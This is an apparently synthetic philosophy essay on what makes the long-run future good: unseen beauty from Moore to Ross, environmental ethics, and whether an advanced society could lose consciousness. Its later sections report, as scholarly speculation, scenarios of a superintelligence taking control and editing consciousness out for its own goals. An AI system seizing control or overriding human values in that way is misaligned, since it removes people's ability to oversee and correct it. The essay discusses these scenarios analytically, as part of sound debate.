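# What makes a future good: conscious experience, human appreciation and the state of the world

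## The questions behind "a good future"

Value theory is the part of philosophy that studies what is good and bad, as distinct from what people ought to do. One of its disputes is about what would make the long-run future good. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) point out in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that our species would have over 200,000 years left if it lasted as long as a typical mammalian species, and that the Earth could stay habitable for humans for another billion years. Some philosophers hold that such a future would be good because someone lives through it and appreciates it, and some of them add that this someone should be human. Others hold that it would be good because of what the world then contains, regardless of who, if anyone, is there. Since the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore published *Principia Ethica* in 1903, philosophers have tested their answers on imagined worlds,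 such as a beautiful planet that nobody ever sees or a galaxy full of happy people. These cases are hard to use without a few concepts, especially for anyone who assumes they all address the same question.

### Good as an end, good for someone, and simply good

Something has instrumental value if it is good for what it leads to, as money is good for what it buys. It has final value if it is good for its own sake, and pleasure is the least controversial candidate. Many writers say "intrinsic value" instead, but that phrase also implies that the value depends only on the thing's internal properties. In *Two distinctions in goodness* (first published in 1983), Korsgaard (2012) warns against conflating the two ideas, and *A Distinction in Value* (1999) lists several philosophers who argue that some final values are not intrinsic. A letter in a dead friend's handwriting might be an example, since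 a perfect forgery would have the same internal properties but, many people would say, none of the value. If final value can depend on a thing's history, then a future civilisation might be worth more for having descended from ours, a possibility we rule out if we assume that all final value is intrinsic.

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than which. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, treats it as a ranking of possible worlds, where a possible world is very roughly a complete history of everything. An outcome therefore already includes every experience anyone has in it. The goodness being ranked is agent-neutral, meaning it reflects no particular individual's perspective. An axiology does not by itself settle what anyone must do. For example, a person can think a world with more happy people is better and still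 deny that anyone has a duty to have children.

Being good for someone differs from being good without qualification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. If a world contained one person, whose life went well for her, and nothing else of value, we could ask whether that world was good or only contained something good for her. Moore thought this question was confused. He argued that someone who calls pleasure "good for me" can mean only that the pleasure is good or that her getting it is good, and the "for me" adds nothing. *Well-Being* replies that Moore assumes what he set out to prove, that plain "good" is enough for every evaluation we might want to make. Richard Kraut, by contrast, has tried, where appropriate, to do without plain "good" and use only "good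 for" and reasons for action.

If Moore is right that something can be good without being good for anyone, a good world with nobody in it is at least a coherent idea. But if "good for" is the only kind of goodness, a world has no value of any kind unless it contains something whose life can go well or badly.

### Three theories of welfare

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) sorted theories of welfare into three families, which most philosophers still use. Suppose a woman joins an amateur choir. She enjoys the rehearsals, badly wants to sing well, and believes the other singers have become her friends.

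Hedonists hold that welfare consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The choir is therefore good for her only to the extent that she enjoys it or that it leads to pleasure later. Suppose she sings flat, and the others find her tiresome but are too polite to show it. If she never finds out, a hedonist has to say that she has lost nothing.

A desire theorist disagrees, because the singer wants to sing well, not just to feel that she did. On the standard version of this theory, a desire is satisfied when the thing wanted happens, whatever the person feels. So she can also be better off than she feels. If she wants the choir to flourish, and it does after she moves abroad, she has got something she wanted even if she never hears about it.

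On an objective list theory, certain things, perhaps friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people even if they neither want nor enjoy them. The woman lacks the friendships she thinks she has, which is a loss even if it never hurts her. If she had gone to the choir unwillingly but learned how a fugue works and made one real friend, the list theorist would say that the choir did her good. Many people find this high-handed. One response is a hybrid theory, on which the goods on the list benefit a person only when she also enjoys or wants them. Of the theories of welfare, the hybrid is closest to the idea that a good future needs appreciation. By appreciation, philosophers mean being conscious of something good and responding to it fittingly, with pleasure, admiration or love.

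All three are theories of what is good for someone. Welfarism adds the claim that only welfare has final value. A list theorist about welfare could reject that claim and say that the music has value of its own, besides anything it does for the singers.

### Why appreciation and outcomes are not rivals

A person can care about both appreciation and outcomes. A classical hedonistic utilitarian, for example, judges acts entirely by their outcomes and counts only experiences when she evaluates an outcome. Moore also judged acts by their outcomes, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy* (2005) classes him as an "ideal" consequentialist, meaning that he counted goods other than pleasure. He and the utilitarian therefore disagree about what makes an outcome good, and whether a good outcome requires an experience is only one of the things they might disagree about.

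The contrast between appreciation and outcomes conflates at least five questions, and answering one rarely settles the others.

Must a good future contain any experience at all? Here the relevant notion is phenomenal consciousness: a being is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in its state. Sentience is narrower, the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad, so that a creature which saw colours but never liked or minded anything would be conscious without being sentient. The experience requirement is the claim that nothing in a world has final value unless some conscious being is part of it. (The phrase also has a narrower use, in which it limits only what can count towards someone's welfare. It is consistent to accept that limit and still think that an unseen waterfall has value, just not value for anyone.)

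Consciousness also bears on moral status, which a being has if it or its interests matter morally in their own right. According to Mogensen's survey of the field, many philosophers think sentience is both necessary and sufficient for moral status. Some think consciousness without good or bad feelings may be enough. A few would grant moral status to beings that have preferences but no consciousness, and a minority extend it to organisms with no mental life.

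If a good future requires experience, it may still be an open question whether the experience must respond to something real and worthwhile. The choir singer's pleasure is a response to friendships that do not exist. Something can also be real without being worthwhile. John Rawls made famous the case of a brilliant Harvard mathematician who, fully informed of her options, wants above all to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. The grass is real, but it is unclear whether a future full of contented grass-counters would be a good one.

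Views also differ on whether extra happy lives make a future better. On the total view they do, because an outcome is better the greater the sum of welfare in it. Philosophers with a person-affecting view care "about making lives good but not about making good lives", as the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper puts it. One can also want humanity to last without wanting more people. Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts the aim of maximising happy lives with the idea that humanity itself has final value and that sustaining it is the appropriate response. He argues that cherishing a thing does not commit anyone to wanting more instances of it. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, agrees that one can value the Great Sphinx without wanting a second Sphinx, but objects that humanity is more like a forest, whose trees die, so whoever wants to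 keep it has to keep planting. Her objection seems right, but it only commits Frick to wanting enough people for humanity to go on, not as many as possible.

A fourth question is whether those who have the experiences must be human, or connected with us in some other way. Such a requirement fits poorly with agent-neutral goodness, since who counts as "us" depends on somebody's point of view. One answer is that the connection is a historical fact that gives the later civilisation some of its final value, like the handwriting in the letter. Another is that it gives us reasons without making the outcome better. Handfield gives an answer of the second kind in *A good exit*, where he argues that the chief reasons for prolonging our species are partial ones, which arise from the attachments and projects of its last few generations.

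Finally, does it matter whether what people do makes a difference? Suppose the choir's concert would have sounded exactly the same without the woman in it. A hedonist would say this matters only if it spoils the woman's evening, while someone who includes achievement on the list of goods may say that her part in the concert was not an achievement.

A hedonistic classical utilitarian answers yes to the questions about experience and numbers, and no to the other three. Someone who wants humanity to carry on at its present size, making its own discoveries, might well care about everything except numbers. Both could say they value experience, but they would choose very different futures.

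### Who belongs to "humanity"

Philosophers disagree about what "human" covers, which complicates the question about human beings. In the narrow sense, humanity is the species *Homo sapiens*, and the EA Forum's *Human extinction* defines human extinction as the destruction of all the species' members. Other definitions are broader. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described what is at risk as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and he later gave this as his definition of humanity. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* together with any descendants of at least comparable moral status, "even if they are non-biological".

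The two broad definitions also differ. Bostrom's requires intelligence and an origin on Earth, while Greaves and MacAskill's requires descent from humans and moral status. An intelligent machine civilisation from Earth with no moral status would seem to count as humanity under Bostrom's definition but not under Greaves and MacAskill's.

Finneron-Burns thinks that the narrow definition counts too many cases as the survival of humanity. She imagines a virus that removes everyone's ability to reason, so that *Homo sapiens* survives without complex language, art or science. She also imagines a catastrophe that leaves one couple alive, able to feed themselves and reproduce but not to rebuild the population. The species exists in both cases, but she thinks many of us would say that humanity was over. On her own definition, humanity is human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, so it ends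 if machines replace us, however capable they are. She admits that anyone who includes bodies has to explain why they are so important. Drawing on Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us, she answers that we feel a kinship with our own kind. That may be a good reason for us to prefer human successors, but it is much weaker support for the claim that a future without them would be worse from an impartial point of view.

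Mogensen suspects that no definition is neutral, because the right one depends on why we care about survival. If the aim is to conserve something valuable that exists now, it makes sense to count only beings who resemble us in body and mind. If the aim is for those who control the future to have good values, resemblance matters less than whether our descendants changed for the right reasons.

This is why two people can both sincerely oppose "human extinction" and hardly agree at all. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) describes one person who wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and another who accepts the broad definition while working to create a species that will supplant *Homo sapiens*. Torres's terms in Salon (2023) help distinguish their views. Extinction is terminal if our species dies out forever, final if it also leaves no successors, and normative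 if it has successors but they lack some attribute or capacity, which for many philosophers would be consciousness. Replacement by conscious machines would be terminal but not final extinction, and the second person might not regard it as a loss.

They could also agree on what "human" means and still object to different things. Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the condition afterwards. People who hold what Torres calls an equivalence view, as Torres does with some qualifications, think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in dying out. Further-loss theorists think the absence afterwards is also bad, and many think it is by far the greater part of the harm.

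### What a thought experiment can establish

An imagined case lets a philosopher vary one feature of a world and hold the rest fixed, which no real comparison allows. Such cases are mainly useful for testing whether someone's beliefs are consistent. In an example from the encyclopedia's entry on well-being, a soul waiting to be born may choose either eighty years of fulfilling human life or the life of a barely sentient oyster with faint pleasures, lasting as long as the soul likes. If welfare depends only on the duration and intensity of pleasure, as Jeremy Bentham thought, then a long enough oyster life must be the better choice. Many people would choose the human life however long the oyster's lasted, so they cannot consistently accept Bentham's view. But the case does not show whether they should reject his view or change their choice, and some philosophers are content to choose the oyster.

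Intuitions can also be mistaken, and a hedonist may be able to explain why ours would be. People get more pleasure from music or friendship if they believe these things are valuable apart from the pleasure, so the belief would be worth having even if it were false. This weakens the evidence against hedonism but does not remove it. It also does not favour hedonism in particular, since every theory of welfare relies on reflective judgement at some point.

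People may also not be imagining the case as described. The choir singer never finds out what the others think of her, but it is hard to picture her without imagining the moment she does, and wincing. Large numbers are even harder to imagine accurately. Torres observes that the difference between three deaths and four feels much greater than the difference between 1,984,723 and 1,984,724, though both are one death, and there is no reason to expect our feelings to be more reliable about happy lives. Minds unlike ours are also hard to imagine. Mogensen concentrates on human beings and other animals partly because possible digital minds could be so alien that it is "easy to get lost in conceptual fog".

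## A beautiful world with nobody to see it

### Sidgwick's claim and Moore's reply

Henry Sidgwick, the utilitarian who taught Moore at Cambridge, thought the experience requirement was close to obvious. In *The Methods of Ethics* he wrote that, leaving aside the qualities of human beings, we find nothing good "out of relation to human existence, or at least to some consciousness or feeling". People call scenery good because it is beautiful, but he thought no one would consider it rational to produce beauty in nature that no human being could ever contemplate. When people say that beauty is objective, he argued, they usually mean that there is a standard of beauty valid for all minds, not that beauty exists without relation to any mind.

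Sidgwick conceded that people can devote themselves to making beautiful things without thinking about who will see them. But he expected most people to agree, on reflection, that beauty and knowledge are worth seeking only to the extent that they contribute to happiness or to the excellence of human existence. This claim is much stronger than the experience requirement. Someone could think that a beautiful valley has no value with nobody in it, and still think that its value to visitors goes beyond making them happier or better people.

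Moore quotes the passage in *Hedonism*, the third chapter of *Principia Ethica*, and answers that he does consider it rational. He asks the reader to imagine the most beautiful world possible, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in such proportion that nothing jars, and then the ugliest, a single heap of filth without one redeeming feature. No human being has ever lived or ever could live in either world, so nobody can enjoy the first or be disgusted by the second. Moore still cannot help thinking it better that the beautiful world should exist, and that we would do well to produce it rather than the other if we could. Anyone who agrees, even in this extreme case, has to give up Sidgwick's principle, which allows no exceptions.

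Moore admits that nobody will ever face this choice, and that real choices always have some effects on conscious beings that matter more than mere beauty. He also admits that the beautiful world would be better still with people in it to enjoy it, but he does not think this helps Sidgwick. If the beauty makes the world better when nobody is there, he argues, it also adds something when people are there, on top of whatever their enjoyment is worth, so it is part of the end and not only a means to it.

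Moore excludes only human beings, but Sidgwick's fallback was "some consciousness or feeling", so the argument must exclude animals too. The comparison with filth also doesn't show that unseen beauty is good. Someone could prefer the beautiful world because the filth is bad, while thinking that the beautiful world has no value. This person would still disagree with Sidgwick, but would have no reason to create the beautiful world rather than leave the space empty. A better test is to compare the beautiful world with an empty universe, but it is much less obvious that the beautiful world is better in that case.

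### Isolation and organic unity

Moore's general test for intrinsic value, which he called the method of isolation, is to ask whether a universe containing only the thing in question would be good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the point is to keep a thing's external relations out of the judgement by making sure that it has none. This suits Moore, who thought that intrinsic value can depend only on a thing's internal properties, but it is less suitable for people who disagree with him. The dead friend's letter, alone in a universe that never contained the friend, is only marks on paper, so the method misses any final value the letter owes to its history. It would also miss any final value a beautiful thing gains when somebody sees it.

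Moore had another way to account for what observers add, his principle of organic unities, which says that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts' values. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia*, he illustrates this with a beautiful object and someone's consciousness of it. The object alone has comparatively little value. Consciousness alone cannot have much either, because we are also conscious when we are aware of something neutral, such as a blank wall, and that is worth very little. Yet being conscious of a beautiful object has great value, more than the object's value and the value of consciousness added together.

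Moore gives no figures, but suppose the beauty alone is worth 1, the contemplation alone 2, and the two together 100. Moore holds that a thing's relations never change its intrinsic value, so the parts keep exactly the value they had alone, and the remaining 97 must belong to the whole. He calls the 97 the whole's value "as a whole" and the total of 100 its value "on the whole". A philosopher who rejects his view about relations can assign the 97 to one of the parts instead. The encyclopedia calls Moore's version holistic and the alternative the variability version.

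| | Beauty | Contemplation | The whole "as a whole" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic (Moore) | 1 | 2 | 97 | 100 |
| Variability, extra value in the beauty | 98 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Variability, extra value in the contemplation | 1 | 99 | 0 | 100 |

The versions always give the same total, but they differ about what happens when the last observer leaves. For Moore, a mountain is worth 1 before and after, and the loss is of a larger whole that included it. If the extra value was in the beauty, the mountain's own value drops from 98 to 1 although nothing about the rock has changed. This is less strange than it sounds if final value can depend on relations, as it seems to in the case of the letter. Placing the value in the beauty may also be closer to how people think when they love a mountain, since they care about the mountain and not their seeing it.

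Moore meant something fairly demanding by contemplation. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia*, he writes that someone who sees a picture and knows it is beautiful does not appreciate it unless they also feel an emotion appropriate to what is beautiful in it. The emotion is not enough on its own. If a man had the feelings proper to Beethoven's Fifth Symphony without any awareness of the notes, Moore doubts that this would be worth much. Hearing every note without noticing how they form melodies and harmonies would not be enough either. Moore also thought contemplation better when its object is real than when it is an illusion, and he held that the same emotion felt towards something ugly can make the whole state of mind bad. A world could therefore be full of conscious beings and contain hardly any appreciation.

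Organic unities also show how someone can accept the experience requirement and reject hedonism. Sidgwick argued that if we take the pleasure out of, say, someone's enjoyment of knowledge, what remains has no value, so all the value must have been in the pleasure. Moore replied that this does not follow. If the knowledge alone is worth 0, the pleasure alone 2, and the two together 100, then removing the pleasure removes all the value, even though the pleasure alone accounts for only 2 of the 100. Skelton (2019), in *Late Utilitarian Moral Theory and Its Development*, suggests two answers Sidgwick could give. One is that it is mysterious how things with little or no value can combine into something of great value. The other is that pleasure in knowledge is a new and distinctly pleasurable state, and its pleasantness explains the extra value. The mystery does not seem very deep, since a chord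 has qualities that none of its notes has. The second answer is better, but it will persuade only people who already think that an equally pleasant state with a trivial object would be just as good.

### Moore's retreat

In *The Ideal*, Moore concedes that the value of unseen beauty is "so small as to be negligible" compared with the value of being conscious of beauty, and that Sidgwick was right to that extent. According to the encyclopedia, he allows elsewhere in the book that unseen beauty may have no value at all. By *Ethics* (1912), as Skelton notes, Moore thinks that every intrinsic good contains both feeling and some other form of consciousness, and that nothing can be bad unless it contains some feeling. On this view, the unseen beautiful world is not good, the unseen heap of filth is not bad, and it makes no difference which of them exists.

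Moore's two concessions are easy to confuse. A negligible value still exists, and in 1903 that was all Moore needed to refute Sidgwick. In 1912 he accepted the experience requirement, but only by implication, in a remark near the end of the book, and he did not explain what had been wrong with his earlier judgement.

The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross agreed with the later Moore. Like Moore, he held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its internal properties, and he liked to test claims about value on imaginary universes. In *The Right and the Good* (1930) he asks us to imagine a universe with no minds, and says we will find nothing in it that we can call good in itself. The goods on his own list are virtue, knowledge, pleasure, and the distribution of pleasure according to virtue, all of which require minds. Ross also held, in his lecture *The Nature of Goodness*, that a great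 part of our duty is to bring what is good into existence. If he is right about the universe without minds, that duty does not include making such a universe beautiful.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore's claim about unseen beauty was one of the most contested in *Principia Ethica* in the years after its publication. Ross tried nearly the same thought experiment and reached the opposite conclusion. Moore himself also reversed his view nine years after the book came out, so the intuition is weak evidence in either direction.

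### A million unseen planets

Even if the beauty of one unseen world has negligible value, the beauty of many such worlds could add up to something significant. Suppose a beautiful planet that nobody ever sees is worth a millionth as much as an equally beautiful one whose inhabitants appreciate it. If values add, a million unseen planets are worth as much as one appreciated planet. Our galaxy has at least a hundred billion stars. If one in a thousand had a beautiful planet that nobody would ever see, these planets would together be worth a hundred appreciated ones. A smaller fraction raises the number needed, so at a billionth it would take a billion unseen planets to equal one appreciated planet.

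So Moore cannot safely say that, in every actual choice, some effect on conscious beings will outweigh mere beauty. A civilisation might dismantle two million beautiful, unseen planets for materials to make one more world that people can live in and appreciate. On these figures, it would destroy twice as much value as it created.

Moore cannot easily use organic unities to block the addition, even though they allow a whole to be worth less than the sum of its parts. On his version of the principle, the parts keep their value inside the whole, so the million planets still contribute 1 between them. To keep the total negligible, he would have to say that the collection has a value "as a whole" of nearly −1, and that this gets worse with every planet added. It is hard to see why the existence of many beautiful planets would be so bad.

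Defenders of appreciation have other replies. The simplest is to follow Ross and the later Moore and say that unseen beauty is worth nothing, so a million times its value is still nothing. They must then accept that it does not matter whether an unseen universe is beautiful or foul.

They can also say that appreciation is superior in kind, so that no amount of unseen beauty equals one appreciated planet. Unseen beauty would then only break ties, which is close to Moore's remark that we must always put the pursuit of greater goods before the pursuit of beauty. But appreciation comes in degrees. Suppose a long line of people are looking at a valley, each slightly less attentive than the last, from someone enraptured to someone who barely notices it. If rapture outweighs any number of unseen valleys and bare awareness does not, then somewhere along the line a tiny lapse of attention makes more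 difference than the beauty of a whole galaxy. If bare awareness outweighs them too, then a bored passenger's glance out of a window is worth more than that galaxy's unseen beauty.

Another option is to cap the total value of unseen beauty, so that each additional beautiful planet adds less and the total never reaches the value of one planet that someone appreciates. But then the value of sparing a beautiful planet here would depend on how many others exist in galaxies nobody can reach, and that number seems irrelevant.

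Finally, a defender could accept the addition and point out that it threatens little. If people come to a beautiful planet and leave it as beautiful as they found it, its value goes up a millionfold. Unseen beauty conflicts with appreciation only where people would have to destroy the beauty to make appreciation possible. Someone who is sure that Moore's beautiful world is better than his ugly one should probably accept the sum, though anyone who was never sure may find it easier to give unseen beauty no value.

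### The last man

Environmental philosophers returned to Moore's question seventy years later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics*, their subject emerged in the early 1970s as a challenge to the assumption that humans are morally superior to other species, and as a search for arguments that nature has intrinsic value. One of the best-known arguments is in *Is there a need for a new, an environmental ethic* by the Australian philosopher Richard Routley (1973), who thought that ethics should recognise the intrinsic value of nonhuman and even nonsentient things. Routley imagines that every human being but one has died. The last man spends his remaining time destroying every other living thing he can, animal or plant, and we can suppose he does it painlessly. He harms no other person, and nobody will ever miss what he destroys. Routley thinks the last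 man does something wrong, which would not be true if only human interests counted.

In a companion case, Routley imagines a last generation who know they can have no children and who strip the planet, perhaps only to satisfy their own needs. For nature's value to make this wrong, it has to outweigh some benefit to people. The last man gains almost nothing from his destruction, so any value above zero would be enough to make it wrong.

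Some environmental philosophers see no need to claim that nature is valuable in itself, because human well-being depends on a healthy environment. That dependence is a good reason to protect forests in ordinary circumstances, but it gives the last man no reason to stop destroying them.

Lamb's *The Last Man* examines what the example does and does not show. Routley concludes that the man acts wrongly, which is not the same as saying that the world is worse afterwards. We might condemn him for wanton destructiveness, as we might condemn someone who spent his last hours cursing the dead. He also kills animals, and even a painless death deprives an animal of pleasures it would have had. Sidgwick, who acknowledged that most utilitarians count the pleasures of animals, could object to that without attributing value to unseen nature. To test whether unseen nature has value, we can suppose that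 the animals are already dead and that lightning burns down the last forest an hour after the man dies, and then ask whether the fire makes the world any worse.

Even the last forest differs from Moore's worlds, which have never had anybody in them, because it stands in a world where people once lived and some of them loved forests. The experience requirement applies to a world's whole history, so someone who accepts it can consistently regret the fire. Only a stricter requirement, that someone must be conscious of a thing at the time for it to have value, would rule out that regret.

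It therefore matters whether a forest has value only while someone is present to value it. Suppose it does. If the last man alive cares nothing for forests, the forest has presumably already lost its value, so he has none to destroy. If he loves the forest, he would do harm by burning it a minute before his death, but not by setting a fuse to burn it a minute after.

The American philosopher J. Baird Callicott avoids this by separating the source of value from the things that have it. He thinks that all value comes from human consciousness, but that people can value things other than themselves and their experiences for their own sake, as parents value a newborn child. People who lived before the last man could value forests that would outlive them, and we can value those forests too when we think about his case. Callicott's view therefore leaves room to condemn him.

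Such a view has less clear implications for a world that nobody ever inhabits. Moore's beautiful world is better than the heap of filth if we judge it by our own attitudes, but it has no value if we judge it by the attitudes of its inhabitants, because there are none. Using our own attitudes gives the answer Moore wanted in 1903, but for a reason he would have rejected. If we delighted in filth, the heap of filth would be the better world. The value of the unseen world would then depend on who was ranking it, and it would be hard to call that value agent-neutral.

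Holmes Rolston, another American environmental philosopher, thinks that things can have value without anyone valuing them. A tree heals its wounds, resists disease and makes seeds, and things can go well or badly for it although it feels nothing. Rolston concludes that living nature had value long before anyone was there to notice. On this view, value doesn't depend on our attitudes, but the argument relies on a step from what is good for a tree to what is simply good. A drought is bad for the tree, but it takes a further argument to show that the drought makes the world worse. The same reasoning would also seem to give value to whatever is good for the smallpox virus. And an argument from the good of organisms doesn't cover everything in Moore's world, since sunsets and stars have no good of their own. Moore in 1903 would have seen some value in a lifeless planet of magnificent ice cliffs,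 but Rolston's point about trees gives no reason to agree with him.

One could also quickly dismiss all such claims by defining value as something that depends on human beings. Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, reply that we already understand the word "value", and that ordinary usage does not restrict it this way. A definition that adds the restriction therefore makes a substantive claim, which others may reject. The Routleys are right, but their reply leaves open whether a forest has value with nobody there.

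### The observer in the reader's mind

Someone who imagines an unseen world is, in a sense, looking at it. Sprigge (2000), in *Is the esse of intrinsic value percipi?*, suspects that this misled Moore, and that Moore was really imagining a beautiful world as it appears to a consciousness enjoying it. In Sprigge's view, we get the idea of goodness from pleasure, and to believe that something would be good is to feel some pull towards its existing. When he tries, as Moore did, to think of things outside all consciousness as good, he finds that he is imagining them as having an attraction that only pleasurable experiences can have.

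Sprigge is largely reporting what he finds when he looks into his own mind, and Moore could say that he finds something else. Sprigge's argument also resembles George Berkeley's argument that nobody can conceive of a tree that no one perceives, because whoever tries is conceiving of it. The usual reply to Berkeley is that the person imagining a scene need not be part of it. For example, a novelist can invent a shipwreck with no survivors or witnesses.

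That reply works well enough for trees, but less well for beauty. A sunset is how the sky looks from some place on a turning planet, and mountains may be majestic only to creatures of roughly our size. When Moore describes the heap of filth, he fills it with whatever is most disgusting "to us". His definition of beauty in *Principia* raises the same difficulty, because it defines the beautiful as that of which the admiring contemplation is good in itself. Calling the unseen world beautiful then means that it would be good to contemplate it. That is a good reason to let someone see it, but Moore has stipulated that nobody ever can. A medicine that no one could ever take would still be the kind of thing that cures people, but it is hard to see what would be good about its existence. Moore could answer that beauty, unlike medicine, is not good merely for its effects, but that is the claim he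 introduced the two worlds to establish.

Readers may also be influenced by imagining that they are the ones choosing. Moore asks whether it would be well for us to produce the beautiful world, and most people would dislike having made a heap of filth, even one they would never see. We can remove this influence by supposing that chance settles which world exists and that nobody will ever know. We can also remove the scenery by replacing the mountains and the filth with two arrangements of matter, one ordered in intricate patterns that no creature's senses could detect and the other jumbled. Many people who preferred Moore's beautiful world would probably care much less which of these existed, which suggests that an imagined observer accounted for some of their preference. This doesn't show that the observer accounted for all of it, because a dull description can also hide something valuable,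 just as few people could tell from a table of air pressures that Beethoven's Fifth was worth hearing.

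## An advanced society without consciousness

Moore's unseen worlds contain mountains or filth, but nothing in them thinks or acts. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes an unseen world with an advanced society, which he likens to a Disneyland without children. The society contains structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, and it achieves economic and technological wonders, but it has no being "that is conscious or whose welfare has moral significance".

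A society without consciousness would also contain no suffering. If it has no value at all, it is as good as an empty galaxy and better than a galaxy full of misery. It would be bad because it takes the place of something better. In Torres's terms, it would be a normative extinction, because humanity's successors would lack consciousness.

Bostrom stipulates that the society lacks both consciousness and morally significant welfare. This leaves open whether a society without consciousness must also lack welfare. Someone who thinks an unconscious machine's life can go well may accept that a society could lose all consciousness but deny that it would be a childless Disneyland.

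### How competition could get rid of consciousness

Bostrom's earlier essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes one way such a society could arise. In its scenario, people can run copies of their minds as software and edit the copies as they like. Copying is quick, so the population grows until most copies earn barely enough to pay for the hardware they run on. A trait that costs more than it brings in then becomes rarer, even if the copies that have it value it highly.

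In one of his scenarios, the copies outsource their mental work. A copy hires a module to do its arithmetic, then one to word its letters, and eventually one to make its decisions, becoming a little more competitive each time. Whether anything conscious survives depends on the cheapest way to divide the work. If the most efficient units are about as large and varied as a human mind, some of them may still be conscious. If they are narrow modules that exchange results in a standard format, a mind like ours would cost more than the same services bought separately. Consciousness could disappear without anyone deciding to abolish it, and the change may be so gradual that no one ever has a clear occasion to object.

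In another scenario, a society's inhabitants are still conscious but have little to enjoy. Bostrom suggests that people dance, joke and make art partly because these are hard-to-fake signs of health and wit. Software that let customers inspect its abilities directly would not need such displays, and software that skipped them would have more time to work than its rivals.

Even a small advantage in reproduction could let unconscious programs outnumber conscious ones. Suppose unconscious programs start as one program in a million and multiply 1% faster per generation than conscious ones. They would make up half the population after about 1,400 generations, which is less than four years for software that copies itself daily. This assumes that the advantage stays constant and that nobody intervenes.

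Bostrom presents all this as a possibility. The blogger Scott Alexander (2014), in *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland*, is more confident, at least that love, family, art and hobbies would disappear. He thinks that brutal competition among minds that can edit themselves must eliminate whatever is not maximally productive, until the economy consists of tiny, fast agents acting on reflex. He then speculates that patterns in economic activity might start to copy themselves, evolve and become intelligent, and that the resulting creatures would mistake the underlying economy for physics. Alexander calls this speculation "total crackpottery", but it illustrates how a society could lose its conscious inhabitants and later acquire others that nobody planned.

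### Whether intelligence brings consciousness with it

Competition removes consciousness only if a system can do the same work with fewer resources without it. Functionalists, who hold that mental states depend on what a system does with information rather than what it is made of, have some reason to doubt this. If planning, reflecting and keeping track of oneself make a system conscious, then selection for those abilities would preserve consciousness too. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports biological evidence from surveyed experts that experiences that feel good or bad seem to have evolved at least twice, in humans and in cephalopods such as octopuses, whose last common ancestor had none. Feeling may therefore be a natural way to make an agent flexible. But in both cases it evolved in animals that had brains made of neurons and had to find food and avoid injury,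 and a machine need not share either constraint.

Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess in *Losing the Future*, by contrast, is that a superintelligence could do without consciousness, though they say they do not understand the question well enough to be confident. Their example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, which would not have played more efficiently if it had chosen its moves by pleasure and pain instead of by its estimated chances of winning. Chess is a narrow task, so Deep Blue is weak evidence about minds that have to reflect on their own aims. They allow that some deep kind of reflection might be conscious in its most efficient form, but doubt that a civilisation would use most of its matter and energy for reflection of that kind. Bostrom's modules raise the same difficulty for the functionalist, because even if every mind with general intelligence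 had to be conscious, an economy could be extremely intelligent without any of its parts being such a mind.

Consciousness might also survive because someone wants it to. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is the main reason to expect any particular feature of our minds to exist in the distant future, and they presume that humans, given the choice, would keep consciousness and happiness. But in the competition Bostrom describes, those who spend resources on conscious lives fall behind those who don't. Those who value consciousness could instead compete as ruthlessly as everyone else until all the resources have owners, and only then use their share for conscious lives. This works if the competition ends and they still care about consciousness by then, but neither is certain. A million years of acting as though they didn't care might change what they value.

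Bostrom's remedy is coordination by a singleton, a single decision-making body at the top level that could tax or forbid whatever drives consciousness out. He argues that under some conditions nothing else would work. But a singleton could also bring about the outcome he fears. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about one superintelligence that takes control and faces no competition. If it isn't conscious to begin with, it would probably have no reason to make itself or its successors conscious, and if it is, it may edit consciousness out as useless for its goals. Pressed to make up a number, they put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at well under 50%, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences lower still.

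### Vulcans and the colour blue

An advanced society without consciousness might be missing something because it has no experiences at all, or only because it has none that feel good or bad. The philosopher David Chalmers separates these possibilities in *Reality+* (2022) by imagining "Vulcans", a more extreme version of the unemotional species in *Star Trek*. They see, hear and think consciously, but never feel pleasure, pain or any other emotion. They can still have aims, such as understanding the universe. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill one for a trivial convenience, and concludes that moral status requires consciousness but not sentience, which here means the capacity to feel good or bad.

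According to the review *All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?* (2020), the American philosopher Shelly Kagan imagines a much simpler being, which can experience only the colour blue, feels no pleasure or pain, and has no preferences about its experience. He thinks we would hesitate to say that it counts morally in its own right. Like a Vulcan, it is conscious without being sentient. If Vulcans matter and this being doesn't, the most likely reason is that Vulcans want things.

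Kagan concludes in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019) that sentience is enough for a being to count morally, and so is agency, the ability to set and pursue goals. But the Vulcans do not establish that agency is enough, because they are conscious as well as having goals, and a being may need both to count. Testing whether agency alone is enough requires a being with goals and no consciousness, and Bostrom's society may contain many such beings.

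| What a being needs in order to count morally | Blue-watcher | Vulcan | Unconscious agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness of any kind | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
| Sentience | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| Consciousness and goals together | Does not count | Counts | Does not count |
| Either sentience or goals (Kagan) | Does not count | Counts | Counts |

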